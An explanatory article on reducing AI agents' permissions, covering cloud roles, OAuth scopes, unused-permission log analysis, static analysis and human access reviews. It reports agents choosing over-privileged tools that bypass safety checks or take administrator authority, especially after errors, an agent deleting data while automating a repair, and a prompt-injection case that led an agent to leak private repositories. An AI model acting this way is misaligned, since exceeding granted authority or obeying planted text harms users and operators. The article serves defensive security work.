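# Reducing the Permissions of AI Agents: Log Analysis, Human Review and the Risk of Breakage

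## What does it mean to reduce an AI agent's permissions?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that sends an email, edits a file or runs a shell command. Most of these calls succeed only if some system has given the agent a permission, which is the right to perform one operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading one storage bucket. Reducing an agent's permissions means removing only those its work does not require.

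The idea of limiting permissions is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles for secure systems. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Fewer privileges also mean fewer ways for privileged programs to interfere with one another, and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse (page reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017).

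### Where an agent's permissions sit

An agent in a company rarely has a single list of permissions. It has several, often in different systems and under different people's control.

At the infrastructure level, a cloud role is a named set of permissions that software can take on. Software that takes on a role receives a credential, which is the key, token or role session it uses to prove its identity and exercise its permissions. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends short-lived role credentials with session policies, which are extra rules that can narrow the role's permissions for one session but cannot widen them.

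An OAuth scope usually limits what an agent can do with data in a user's account. OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one application to act on data held by another service. Under the IETF's *RFC 6750*, part of that standard, the application receives an access token that represents the scope and duration of the grant, and anyone who holds the token can use it. A scope can only restrict access. For example, according to *Scopes for OAuth apps*, published by the code-hosting service GitHub, no GitHub scope gives an application a right that the user lacks.

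Scopes can be very coarse, though. GitHub's `repo` scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, along with collaborators, invitations and more. According to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, scopes currently can't restrict source code access to read-only. An application that only needs to read private code must therefore also have permission to change it, and reviewers can't remove that permission without replacing the scoped token with a finer-grained credential.

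The control closest to the model is the list of tools it may call. Many agents find their tools by connecting to a program called an MCP server, which uses a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitHub (2025) explained that users of its server can enable individual tools. For example, they can enable one tool that writes issues and another that reads file contents, without enabling the rest of the set that each belongs to.

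These layers do not always match. GitHub (2026) describes how the same server treats two kinds of token. With an older "classic" personal access token, the server checks the token's scopes at startup and hides the tools the token cannot operate. With a newer fine-grained token, it shows every tool, and GitHub's programming interface refuses forbidden calls when they arrive. The tool list can therefore overstate what an agent can do or, worse, understate it. Removing a tool from the list does not change the token's permissions, and an agent that can run shell commands on a machine that stores the token can still use them.

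In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause its deployment to perform on any resource, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Reducing an agent's permissions means reducing this authority. Written instructions to the model do not reduce it. Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in an agent's configuration files works only through the model, so later text in the model's context can override it.

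### Forty tools for a two-tool task

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through the MCP server, where its user signs in with a classic token with the `repo` scope. This gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools on that repository.

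Counting tools understates the gap, because a permission combines an operation with a resource. In the paper's scenario, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool worked in every repository, the assistant would have about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, though its job needs only two.

A fine-grained token that can only read that one repository would suit the summary. But the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which the token would block because the fix requires writing code, and the request after that may concern a different repository. This small example shows most of what makes reducing agents' permissions difficult.

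### Own identity and borrowed identity

Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" to mean the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and called it the unit of accountability. With an AI agent, it is not always obvious who the principal is.

An agent can act on its own or on behalf of a user. In what Microsoft calls the unattended case, the agent obtains a token under its own authority, with no user present. This suits background work, and Microsoft's examples are monitoring network logs and running scheduled maintenance. In the attended case, the user signs in, and the service exchanges the user's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions. The agent can then reach only what that user has consented to and is allowed to access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes a similar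 exchange, which produces a token that names both parties and has a narrower scope, targeted at one resource.

Where an administrator can reduce an agent's permissions depends on whose identity the agent uses. If the agent has its own identity, the administrator can remove a permission from it without affecting anyone else. If it borrows a user's identity, its permissions vary with the user, and removing a right from the user's role takes it from the person too. The administrator then has to restrict the scope or the tool list instead.

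The identity an agent uses also affects how useful the logs are. If a service records only the user's name, nobody can tell from its log which reads were the person's and which were the agent's. Microsoft says it created separate agent identities partly to distinguish agents' operations from those of employees. Its July 2026 guidance describes teams that cannot say whether their agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. They tend to find this out during an incident, when the log shows which tool ran but not who authorised it or under what role.

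### Granted, used and needed

Reducing an agent's permissions involves three sets. The granted permissions, G, are everything the agent may do. The used permissions, U, are those the logs show it using during an observation window, which is the number of past days that somebody chooses to examine. The needed permissions, N, are those its legitimate work requires, including rare tasks. An agent cannot use a permission it does not have, so U is a subset of G unless a permission used during the window has since been withdrawn.

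Unused-permission analysis, the automated comparison of grants with logs, puts forward for removal whatever is granted but unused:

G \ U

The excess permissions, the ones that ought to go, are those granted but not needed:

G \ N

Removing the permissions an agent hasn't used is the same as removing those it doesn't need only if the agent has used every granted permission it needs and no others. Otherwise, removing the unused permissions will take away some the agent needs, leave some it doesn't need, or both.

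| | The work needs it | The work does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the window | Analysis keeps it, rightly | Analysis keeps it, wrongly |
| Unused in the window | Analysis proposes removal, wrongly | Analysis proposes removal, rightly |

A permission that is needed but unused, (G ∩ N) \ U, will be wrongly removed if somebody acts on the proposal. This can easily happen with the GitHub assistant. If the window covers only days on which the user asked for issue summaries, the logs contain calls to just two tools, and the analysis proposes removing about 38 others, including those needed for next week's build fix. The same problem can affect an agent whose job is to restore a database after a failure. If a quarter passes without failures, the logs contain no use of the restore permission, although the agent can't do its job without it.

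A permission that the agent has used but does not need, U \ N, stays in place because the log makes it look necessary. There is some evidence that agents use such permissions fairly often. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Kaiyue Yang and others across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have been enough. In a live system, each such choice would leave a log entry that counts in favour of keeping the stronger tool. An attack could also leave such entries. If an intruder steers the agent into reading a private repository, software that only compares lists cannot distinguish the record of that read from a record of legitimate work.

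Lengthening the window can only add permissions to U. This reduces the number of needed permissions that appear unused, but it may increase the number of unneeded ones that appear used.

A more basic problem is that no system records N. It depends on the agent's purpose, which is known mainly to its owner, the person answerable for that purpose and for the agent's access. This is the basic reason for combining log analysis with human judgement, as Parkinson and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, the owner receives suggestions to remove permissions that were unused over a review period. Recurring use of a permission also leads only to a suggestion, because it is evidence that the agent needs the permission from time to time, but not that the agent can safely hold it permanently.

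The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mechanism that mistakenly refuses access is quickly detected, whereas one that mistakenly allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. They were writing about design flaws, but the reasoning also applies to permissions. Wrongly removing a permission ordinarily causes breakage, a loss of function that somebody will complain about, while leaving an excess permission in place prompts no complaint. Breakage may be harder to notice in an agent, which might work around the missing permission and deliver a slightly worse result.

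### How agents come to hold excess

Teams grant much of the excess access at launch. Microsoft's guidance of July 2026 describes a team that gives its agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job looks read-only. The agent then starts fixing the problems it finds, so it needs write access too, and the team grants a wider role than it intended and moves on. Microsoft also warns that teams hand out Owner or Administrator roles to get a pilot working and never revisit them, and that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent. AWS says drift is common even in organisations that started their agents on least-privilege policies.

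An agent that runs on a user's credentials can receive more permissions than it needs all at once. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the vendor Immuta, says excessive permissions are not uncommon, especially in agents set up this way. He thinks an agent should never inherit everything its user can reach. He also thinks the problem is fundamentally different from employees slowly accumulating rights, because one agent may serve several people with different permissions and may create other agents to do part of the work. This is a practitioner's opinion, given without figures, and his company has an interest in the subject. The pattern is even clearer in personal assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Pirch and colleagues note that it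 requires account credentials, local files and keys to outside services before it can act for its user.

An agent can also have excess permissions without anyone having been careless. A general-purpose agent does many kinds of task, so a standing grant has to cover everything that any of them needs. For any single task, most of those permissions may be surplus. Even if an owner cut the grant down to exactly N, the agent would still have more permissions than it needs on a typical day. Task scoping, which means granting permissions for one task and withdrawing them when it ends, aims to remove this excess.

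An alternative is to grant the agent few permissions and have it ask for more. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that this works, because users who want to get on with their work will approve broad requests. They cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that prompts filter out few requests, though it does not by itself show poor judgement, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

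Excess permissions predate AI agents. The same paper cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, in which no language model chooses the steps. Of these workflows, 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Researchers have also measured excess privilege in serverless applications.

### Why it matters when the agent errs or obeys a stranger

An unused permission in a conventional program is often inert because the code never uses it, but an agent may use a permission it has not needed for months. Pirch and colleagues observe that the same skill, a written description of how to do something, can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding context. Scott similarly notes that agents find routes to a goal that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that tries to help by automating a repair and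 deletes something it should have left alone. Removing the right to delete would not improve the agent's judgement, but the system would refuse the deletion request.

Excess permissions matter more when someone other than the user supplies the instruction. A language model reads its user's request and any other material as one body of text, so a sentence planted in that material can work as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues build on a case that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs reported in May 2025. As in the GitHub example, the agent had more access than its task required. A malicious instruction in a public repository steered it into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. The token gave the agent access to private code and the ability to publish, neither of which it needed to summarise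 public issues.

Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside the "lethal trifecta". The danger comes from having all three at once, so the number of permissions an owner removes is a poor measure of how much the risk falls. Removing thirty harmless tools from the GitHub assistant would not prevent this attack, but removing either its access to private repositories or its ability to publish would. Microsoft makes the same argument in its guidance on agents connected to email, files, tickets and code, where each connection looks low-risk by itself.

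The issue summary is easy to fix because the task needs only one of the three ingredients. But an agent that ports private code into a public repository while reading the public's comments on it needs all three, so applying least privilege would not remove any of them. For such cases, Parkinson and colleagues propose that the owner approve each use individually, or that a trusted step clean the input and pass it to a separate session.

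## How does log analysis find unused permissions, and what does it miss?

Unused-permission analysis computes G \ U, the permissions an agent holds (G) minus those it used during the observation window (U). Policies describe permissions in shorthand and logs record calls, so the software must first convert both into lists of individual permissions.

### From policies and logs to a list

The software first expands each policy into the individual permissions it grants. Many cloud policies contain wildcards, in which an asterisk stands for many operations. In AWS's DynamoDB database, for example, `dynamodb:Get*` covers every operation whose name begins with "Get". Predefined roles also bundle many permissions under one name. Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, cite a user with Google Cloud's Project Editor role, which at the time carried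 more than two thousand permissions.

Next, the software works out which permissions each logged call required. This is hard because calls and permissions don't always match one to one. Downloading a file from S3, AWS's storage service, normally requires `s3:GetObject`, but asking for a particular version of the file requires `s3:GetObjectVersion`. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, had to build their own mapping for AWS and say that no cloud provider publishes a complete one. Permissions can also be used indirectly. In an example from Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, a user who edits a virtual machine through the web console also uses the permission to view it, because the console displays the existing settings.

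Someone chooses a period of log history, and the software compares the permissions the agent was granted with those it used in that period, then reports the unused ones. A person usually decides whether to remove any of them.

AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information* shows how much a human reviewer may add to log analysis. An administrator named Paulo waits 90 days and then looks at which services a group of developers has used. They used five in the past week, and a few others only when they were first evaluating AWS. Paulo cuts the policy to the five, plus some actions the group must keep. Removing only the services that went unused for the whole 90 days would have kept the others too, but Paulo decided that the early use didn't show a continuing need.

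### AWS: IAM Access Analyzer

Access Analyzer is a tool within Identity and Access Management (IAM), the part of AWS that holds its roles and policies. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the tool's unused access findings cover roles with no activity in the window, users' unused passwords and access keys, and permissions that active roles haven't used.

The administrator sets the window, which AWS calls the tracking period, to between 1 and 365 days. The AWS walkthrough of the tool uses the default of 90. The tool checks only permissions that have existed for the whole period, so a 90-day window excludes a permission granted last month.

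According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, Access Analyzer uses "last accessed" information, a running record of when each identity last tried to use a service or action, instead of reading the raw logs each time. New activity appears in this record within about four hours, and AWS keeps the information on services for at least 400 days in most regions.

The tool can report whether a role has used any given service, but it can report the use of individual actions only where AWS tracks them. At launch, action-level tracking covered 200 services, according to InfoQ (2023). Since July 2025, AWS (2025) has published machine-readable files showing which actions it tracks. These files are worth checking before relying on a report, because an action can be missing from the last-accessed list if the role lacks the permission or if AWS doesn't track the action.

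AWS also runs the analysis through Security Hub, a product that collects security findings in one place, with the window fixed at 90 days. According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, the product repeats the evaluation every 24 hours and automatically closes a finding once the agent or user uses the permission. Security Hub can also draft a replacement policy that keeps only the permissions in use.

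A related feature, policy generation, builds a new policy from the calls in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, instead of trimming an existing one. It reads at most 90 days and 25 GB of log data, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas*. The new policy leaves out any permission whose use isn't logged, even though a tool that removes only permissions shown to be unused would keep it.

### Google: predicting what the log doesn't show

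Google's IAM recommender makes the same comparison over the last 90 days. By default it waits until a role has been in place for 90 days before recommending a change. For roles granted on a whole project, an administrator can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days, though Google Cloud warns that this may make the recommendations less accurate.

The recommender stands out because it tries to predict which unused permissions the holder will need later. Wang and Yadav explain that it does this because the log can lack permissions that the work requires, for example when a user is on holiday for part of the window or a scheduled job runs only rarely.

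The recommender fills these gaps with a machine learning model. Google trains it partly on which permissions people use together. If many users of permissions A and B also use C, the model will suggest that a new user of A and B may need C. It also learns from Google's predefined roles, whose designers grouped permissions deliberately. It compares the names of permissions too, and so treats reading a dataset and listing its tables as closely related. Google removes user identities and rare usage patterns from the training data, and can adapt the general model to each organisation.

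If P is the set of permissions the model predicts, the recommender is in effect proposing to remove

G \ (U ∪ P)

It then looks for the least permissive role, or combination of roles, that covers both U and P. In Wang and Yadav's example, the user with the Editor role works daily with virtual machines and occasionally reads stored files, so the recommender suggests a role for each task. If no existing role fits well, it may propose a custom role containing only the recommended permissions. Google keeps predefined roles up to date, but an administrator who prefers one has to accept some unused permissions, sometimes many.

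The prediction can help an agent whose rare task resembles something other users often do. For example, the database agent has had no failure to recover from, but if other holders of backup permissions regularly use the restore permission, the model could learn to keep it. However, the model has no information about what the agent is for. It will miss a need unique to one company, and it will keep a permission that usually goes with the job even when the agent's owner never wants it used. Adding P therefore prevents some wrong removals but leaves some extra unneeded permissions in place.

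The recommender also ranks its proposals, putting public access to storage or datasets first, then Google's broadest roles (Owner, Editor and Viewer), then everything else. This order is sensible for a large account, but it doesn't reflect how dangerous an agent is. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can also send messages might hold only narrow roles, so proposals to reduce its permissions would get the lowest priority.

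### What the logs leave out

For many agents, the biggest gap is in their everyday work with data. AWS distinguishes management events, such as creating or deleting a storage bucket, from data events, such as reading a file inside one. Its last-accessed information covers individual actions only for management events. If an agent can read, write and delete files in S3 but only reads them for three months, Access Analyzer detects that the agent used S3 but not that it never deleted a file, so it won't report the delete permission as unused. The policy generator doesn't identify individual actions among data events either, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*. An administrator would have to examine the raw logs, which include data events only if the company records them.

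AWS also doesn't track the use of `iam:PassRole`, a particularly powerful permission. It lets its holder pass a role to an AWS service, which then acts with that role's permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta list it among the permissions an attacker could use to gain wider access. Because its use isn't tracked, Access Analyzer can't show that an agent hasn't used it, and a generated policy omits it even if the agent needs it.

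Access Analyzer's unused-permission findings also cover only services and actions, not individual resources. If an agent may read every bucket in an account but has only ever read one, the analysis treats its read permission as used. The findings therefore omit its access to the other buckets, which is often the more dangerous part of its excess permissions. Such broad grants are common in ordinary cloud software. Of the 789 serverless applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined, 630 used wildcards for resources, and 354 of those had a wildcard covering any resource.

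Log analysis can miss access granted outside the system it examines. AWS's last-accessed reports include only what a role's own policies allow. If a bucket's owner grants the agent read access in the bucket's policy rather than through the agent's role, the report will omit that access. Conversely, a cap elsewhere in the account can block something the role appears to allow. Google's recommender likewise ignores access control lists, which attach permissions directly to a resource, and the separate permission system of Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running software. It also skips any role granted with a condition, so an administrator who has limited a grant this way gets no recommendation about the permissions that remain.

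Neither cloud tool analyses the OAuth scopes of a GitHub token, because GitHub holds the records of both what was granted and what was used. Someone could compare the two in the same way, but a scope as coarse as `repo` leaves little room to cut unused permissions.

Shared credentials hide excess permissions even when the log is complete. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a task-management application whose five functions all run under one policy. The policy grants six operations on a database table, but each function needs only one, so 25 of the 30 grants are unnecessary. The functions create, list, get, update and delete tasks, so together they probably use five of the six operations. An analysis of their shared role would therefore find only one unused permission, even though the function that lists tasks can also delete them. The same would happen if several agents shared one service account.

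A tool server can similarly make several agents appear as one in a log. One agent might summarise issues, another fix builds and a third publish releases, all through a server that holds a single GitHub token. GitHub's log would then show one identity doing all three jobs. Only the server's own records could distinguish the agents, and only if they showed which agent made each call. Separate agent identities, such as those Microsoft has introduced, help only if the identity is passed with each call to the service that logs it.

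These tools also have the least to report when an agent is new, which is when teams often grant too many permissions. With the default settings, both AWS and Google need 90 days of history before they propose a removal, and Google may take up to 10 days to produce its first analysis of a new role. An agent that runs only for a six-week project will therefore finish before either tool proposes removing any of its permissions.

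Some tasks are too rare for any ordinary log window to capture reliably. An agent that closes the company's books once a year may use a certain permission on a single day. Google's 90-day window will usually miss it, while AWS's maximum of 365 days should just about catch it. Even a full year of logs won't show the permissions that the database agent needs only after a failure if nothing fails that year. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that, for software in general, methods that infer policies from request logs miss code paths that nothing has yet triggered.

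Logs can also overstate what an agent uses. AWS's record of service access includes every attempt, even those that AWS refused, so an agent that tries a service by mistake and gets an error will appear to have accessed it. Software can call a Google API method, `testIamPermissions`, to check whether it holds certain permissions, and Google's recommender counts this check as a use of every permission tested. An agent that checks its full list of permissions before each task could therefore make them all look necessary.

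Log analysis also counts an intruder's calls as use. Google's recommender identifies service accounts that can impersonate accounts in other projects, an ability an attacker could use to move through an organisation. If an account is using that ability, the recommender won't suggest removing it, because it can't determine whether the removal would be safe. An attacker moving between projects this way would therefore create the usage that prevents the recommendation.

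### Agents that use more than they need

Mistaken calls may be rare enough to ignore in conventional software, but probably not in agents, which choose their tools afresh for each task. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), 6 of 11 models used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios.

Each scenario contains a task and six simulated tools. Three tools have ordinary privileges and three have higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the company's personnel system, which applies its usual checks and sends notifications. One of the higher-privilege tools writes directly to the employee database, bypassing those checks and notifications.

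The researchers call an agent's choice of tool over-privileged if a less powerful tool would have been enough and the agent had not yet ruled it out. To see how agents respond to setbacks, they made the ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent five turns.

The rates ranged from 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B to below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

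In most models, the most common forms were taking administrator-level authority and bypassing safety checks, which are among the permissions an owner would most like to remove.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with eight models to find out whether agents choose badly because they don't know how powerful each tool is. In one condition, they added a label to every tool description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. In another, they told the agent to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. In a third they combined the two, and in a control the labels gave irrelevant response times.

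They measured early escalation, where the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, separately from any use of a powerful tool. The second measure matters more for log analysis, because a call to a powerful tool leaves a log entry even when the agent has tried the ordinary tools first. The table gives both as percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Early escalation, no labels | Early escalation, labels | Any use, no labels | Any use, labels | Any use, labels and instruction |
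|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

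Labels reduced early escalation by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels didn't reduce it for any model. But on several models, labels mostly postponed the call to the powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and escalated. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before escalating. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and the call succeeded. Every ordinary tool in the test would have worked on a second call, so even the late escalations were unnecessary.

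Low use of powerful tools wasn't always a sign of good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It completed only 19.9% of the scenarios when given neither labels nor the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B frequently called tools that didn't exist.

These percentages aren't reliable estimates for agents at work, because the tools were simulated, there were always three adequate alternatives, and the main test made the first call to each ordinary tool fail. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the failures for the three small models they ran locally, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. The results also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's early escalation rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the repeat. The two studies do show that many models will use a stronger tool without needing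 it, and that temporary failures make some of them much more likely to do so.

Even a low rate can spoil the log. Suppose an agent makes an unnecessary call to a certain tool in a proportion *p* of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that the tool still appears unused after *n* tasks is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and the agent performs 300 tasks in the window, the chance that it never uses the permission is about 5%. The analysis would very likely keep the permission, although the agent never needed it. The busier the agent and the longer the window, the fewer unneeded permissions the analysis will find. If the personnel system returns errors for a single afternoon, agents may turn to the database instead, and the analysis will then count that permission as used for the next 90 days. Counting how often the agent used a permission doesn't show whether the agent needs it, because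 real needs can be as rare as mistakes.

Logs would be more informative if models made fewer over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues found that training models to refuse harmful requests wasn't enough. It greatly improved two models' refusals, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.02%, but that is still far too high to treat the log as a record of which permissions an agent needs.

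### Reading the code instead

Logs show only what a program has done. An alternative is static analysis, which examines source code without running it to find what the program could do. It can find a call in an error handler that has never run, and it isn't affected by an intruder's activity.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta's tool PrivLess does this for serverless applications on AWS, which consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand. PrivLess starts from each function, follows the other code it calls, and collects every request to an AWS service. It then looks up the permissions those requests require and, where it can, traces which bucket or table each request concerns. This gives a set of required permissions R for each function, and the excess is G \ R.

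Code doesn't reveal everything, so PrivLess then adjusts R. It discards any inferred permission that the developer never granted, assuming that the existing policy works. It also restores some granted permissions that it didn't find in the code, such as those for writing logs automatically. It restores a permission only if it belongs to a service the function already uses, matches the kind of access the function makes, and PrivLess hasn't found another function in the application that needs it.

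Of the 789 applications, 376 (47.7%) had more permissions than they needed, according to PrivLess. The median application held 9 and needed 1. The paper's overall possible reduction of 99.65%, from 538,390 permissions granted to 1,896 required, comes mostly from the 184 applications with wildcard permissions, which account for about 98% of the grants. The other applications could still lose 61.78% of theirs. All the applications studied were open-source projects on GitHub, so companies' private systems may differ.

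The researchers also tested the reduced policies on five applications, one of which couldn't be deployed. In the other four, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before in a local imitation of AWS, and 21 of 31 did so on AWS itself, where nine couldn't be tested. In each environment, six of the functions counted as unchanged had failed in the same way under the original and reduced policies. The researchers attribute only one failure to a wrongly removed permission, in a function that reached AWS through third-party code that PrivLess couldn't interpret.

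That failure reflects a general limitation. PrivLess recognises calls made through AWS's standard programming libraries, but misses those that go through some third-party wrappers or directly over the web. It may then leave out a permission the function needs. A log would often catch such a call, whichever library made it, provided the function had run. It therefore makes sense to keep a permission if either method finds it, which leaves

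G \ (U ∪ R)

as the candidates for removal. This protects more rare work than logs alone, at the price of keeping the mistaken uses in U.

R means something different for an agent. In the task-management application, the function that lists tasks contains a call that lists tasks and none that deletes them, whereas an agent's code typically runs whichever tool the model names. An analyst reading the GitHub assistant's code would find that any of the roughly 40 tools might run, and if all of them count as required, there are no permissions to remove. If the agent can run shell commands, the code doesn't even contain a list of what might run, because the model writes the commands as it goes.

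Static analysis can still identify permissions that some agents cannot use. If an agent has no shell and its tools make only three kinds of request to S3, a policy that allows every S3 operation is too broad, whatever the model does. The owner can remove the permissions those requests don't need without waiting 90 days. The remaining permissions cover everything the tools can do, which may still be more than the agent's work requires.

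## What does human review find that logs cannot, and how reliable is it?

Logs and code do not show what an agent is for, so they cannot establish N, the permissions its work needs. Organisations try to establish N through scheduled access reviews, in which a responsible person confirms, reduces or revokes an agent's access.

### Reviewing one agent

Suppose the database agent also makes a backup every night. Reviewing its access starts with choosing the reviewers. For employees' access, *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical team of domain experts, managers, application owners and security administrators.

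An agent also needs more than one reviewer, because the relevant knowledge is usually spread across several people. SC Media's *Where Programs Fail*, a trade-press commentary, points out that business staff often can't judge the technical side of an agent's access, while security teams can see how far the access extends but not whether the business needs it. It suggests that data owners decide on access to sensitive datasets, system owners on administrator rights, and business process owners on everyday access. For the database agent, the reviewers might be the administrator who runs it and a colleague from security.

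The reviewers then need a list of the agent's permissions and the evidence about each one. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, part of its guidance on agents, recommends combining Access Analyzer's findings with activity logs to show which permissions went unused in the review period. Usage data alone isn't enough. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014), which drew on interviews about reviews of employees' access, concluded that reviewers must also understand the person's job and the history of the access policy. For an agent, the equivalent would be a written statement of its purpose and the reason for each permission.

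The table shows how an invented review of the database agent might go.

| Permission | Log, past 90 days | What the owner knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create backups | Used nightly | This is the agent's job | Keep |
| Restore a database | Unused | The agent needs it after a failure | Keep, and record why |
| Write to an archive bucket | Unused | The project that needed it ended in spring | Remove |
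| Read the customer table | Used weekly | It feeds a report that nobody reads any more | Stop the report, then remove |
| Change network settings | Granted two weeks ago, unused | Nobody on the team asked for it | Remove, and investigate |

Review software usually lets a reviewer remove some access and keep the rest. According to Okta's *Security access reviews*, which covers user accounts, a reviewer can revoke access to a whole resource, to specific rights within it, or to the groups that provide the access. The reviewer can also restore access to a resource until the review closes.

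Finally, somebody records the result. AWS recommends keeping timestamped findings, the action taken on each, and a sign-off for every review cycle. It would also help to record why the agent keeps a permission it hasn't used. Otherwise the next reviewer will have to ask again about the unused restore permission, or might remove it without asking.

A decision has no effect until someone changes the policy, and this step is easy to neglect. In a survey by Zluri, which sells access-management software, organisations were least likely to have automated this step. Nearly half of those that had automated some of their review process still made the changes by hand.

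### What the owner can add

The restore and archive permissions look the same in the log because the agent used neither for 90 days. The owner knows that the restore permission is for emergencies and the archive permission is left over from a finished project. AWS similarly notes that automated analysis can't determine whether the agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work.

By contrast, the agent reads the customer table every week, so unused-permission analysis would keep that permission indefinitely. Only someone who knows what happens to the report can tell that the work no longer has a purpose. Reviewers can easily miss this too, because a recent "last used" date looks like a good reason to keep the permission.

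For the network permission, the question is whether a recent change was expected. Software can detect the change, and AWS recommends alerting the security team immediately instead of waiting for the next review. But the alert doesn't show whether a colleague made the change for planned work or an intruder made it to gain wider access. Unused-permission analysis would not help, because the permission is too new.

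Before going through individual permissions, reviewers should ask whether the agent still has a purpose and an owner. If it has no purpose, a single decision can remove all its access. An SC Media commentary gives the example of an agent deployed for a three-month data migration. If the company's process for withdrawing access starts only when an employee leaves, nothing will prompt anyone to withdraw the agent's access when the migration ends. The commentary instead recommends starting the process when a project ends, a system is retired or business needs change.

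Some survey evidence suggests that companies leave agents' access in place. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a 2026 survey by the identity-security vendor Delinea, in which 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations left credentials active until an audit. Only 36% of IT respondents said they could always trace an AI system's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. The answers are self-reported and Delinea sells products in this area, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But if a company can't identify who authorised an agent's access, its reviewers will have trouble finding anyone who can explain why the agent needs it.

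Owners' knowledge is also limited, because they can only forecast whether an agent will need a permission next year. They have an incentive to overestimate the need, since they suffer if the agent stops working and may never notice the risk from an excess permission. It therefore makes sense to ask them for something specific, such as the name of the project or emergency procedure that will use the permission, because "we might need it" is true of almost any permission.

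### Combinations that a list doesn't show

A well-informed reviewer could approve each of an agent's permissions for a good reason and still leave a dangerous arrangement in place. The lethal trifecta is an example within one agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes two problems that can arise between agents.

An agent may be able to approve access it doesn't have itself. A reviewer who checks whether the agent can read payroll data would find no such permission. But if the agent can approve another agent's request to read that data, it still has a good deal of control over who sees it.

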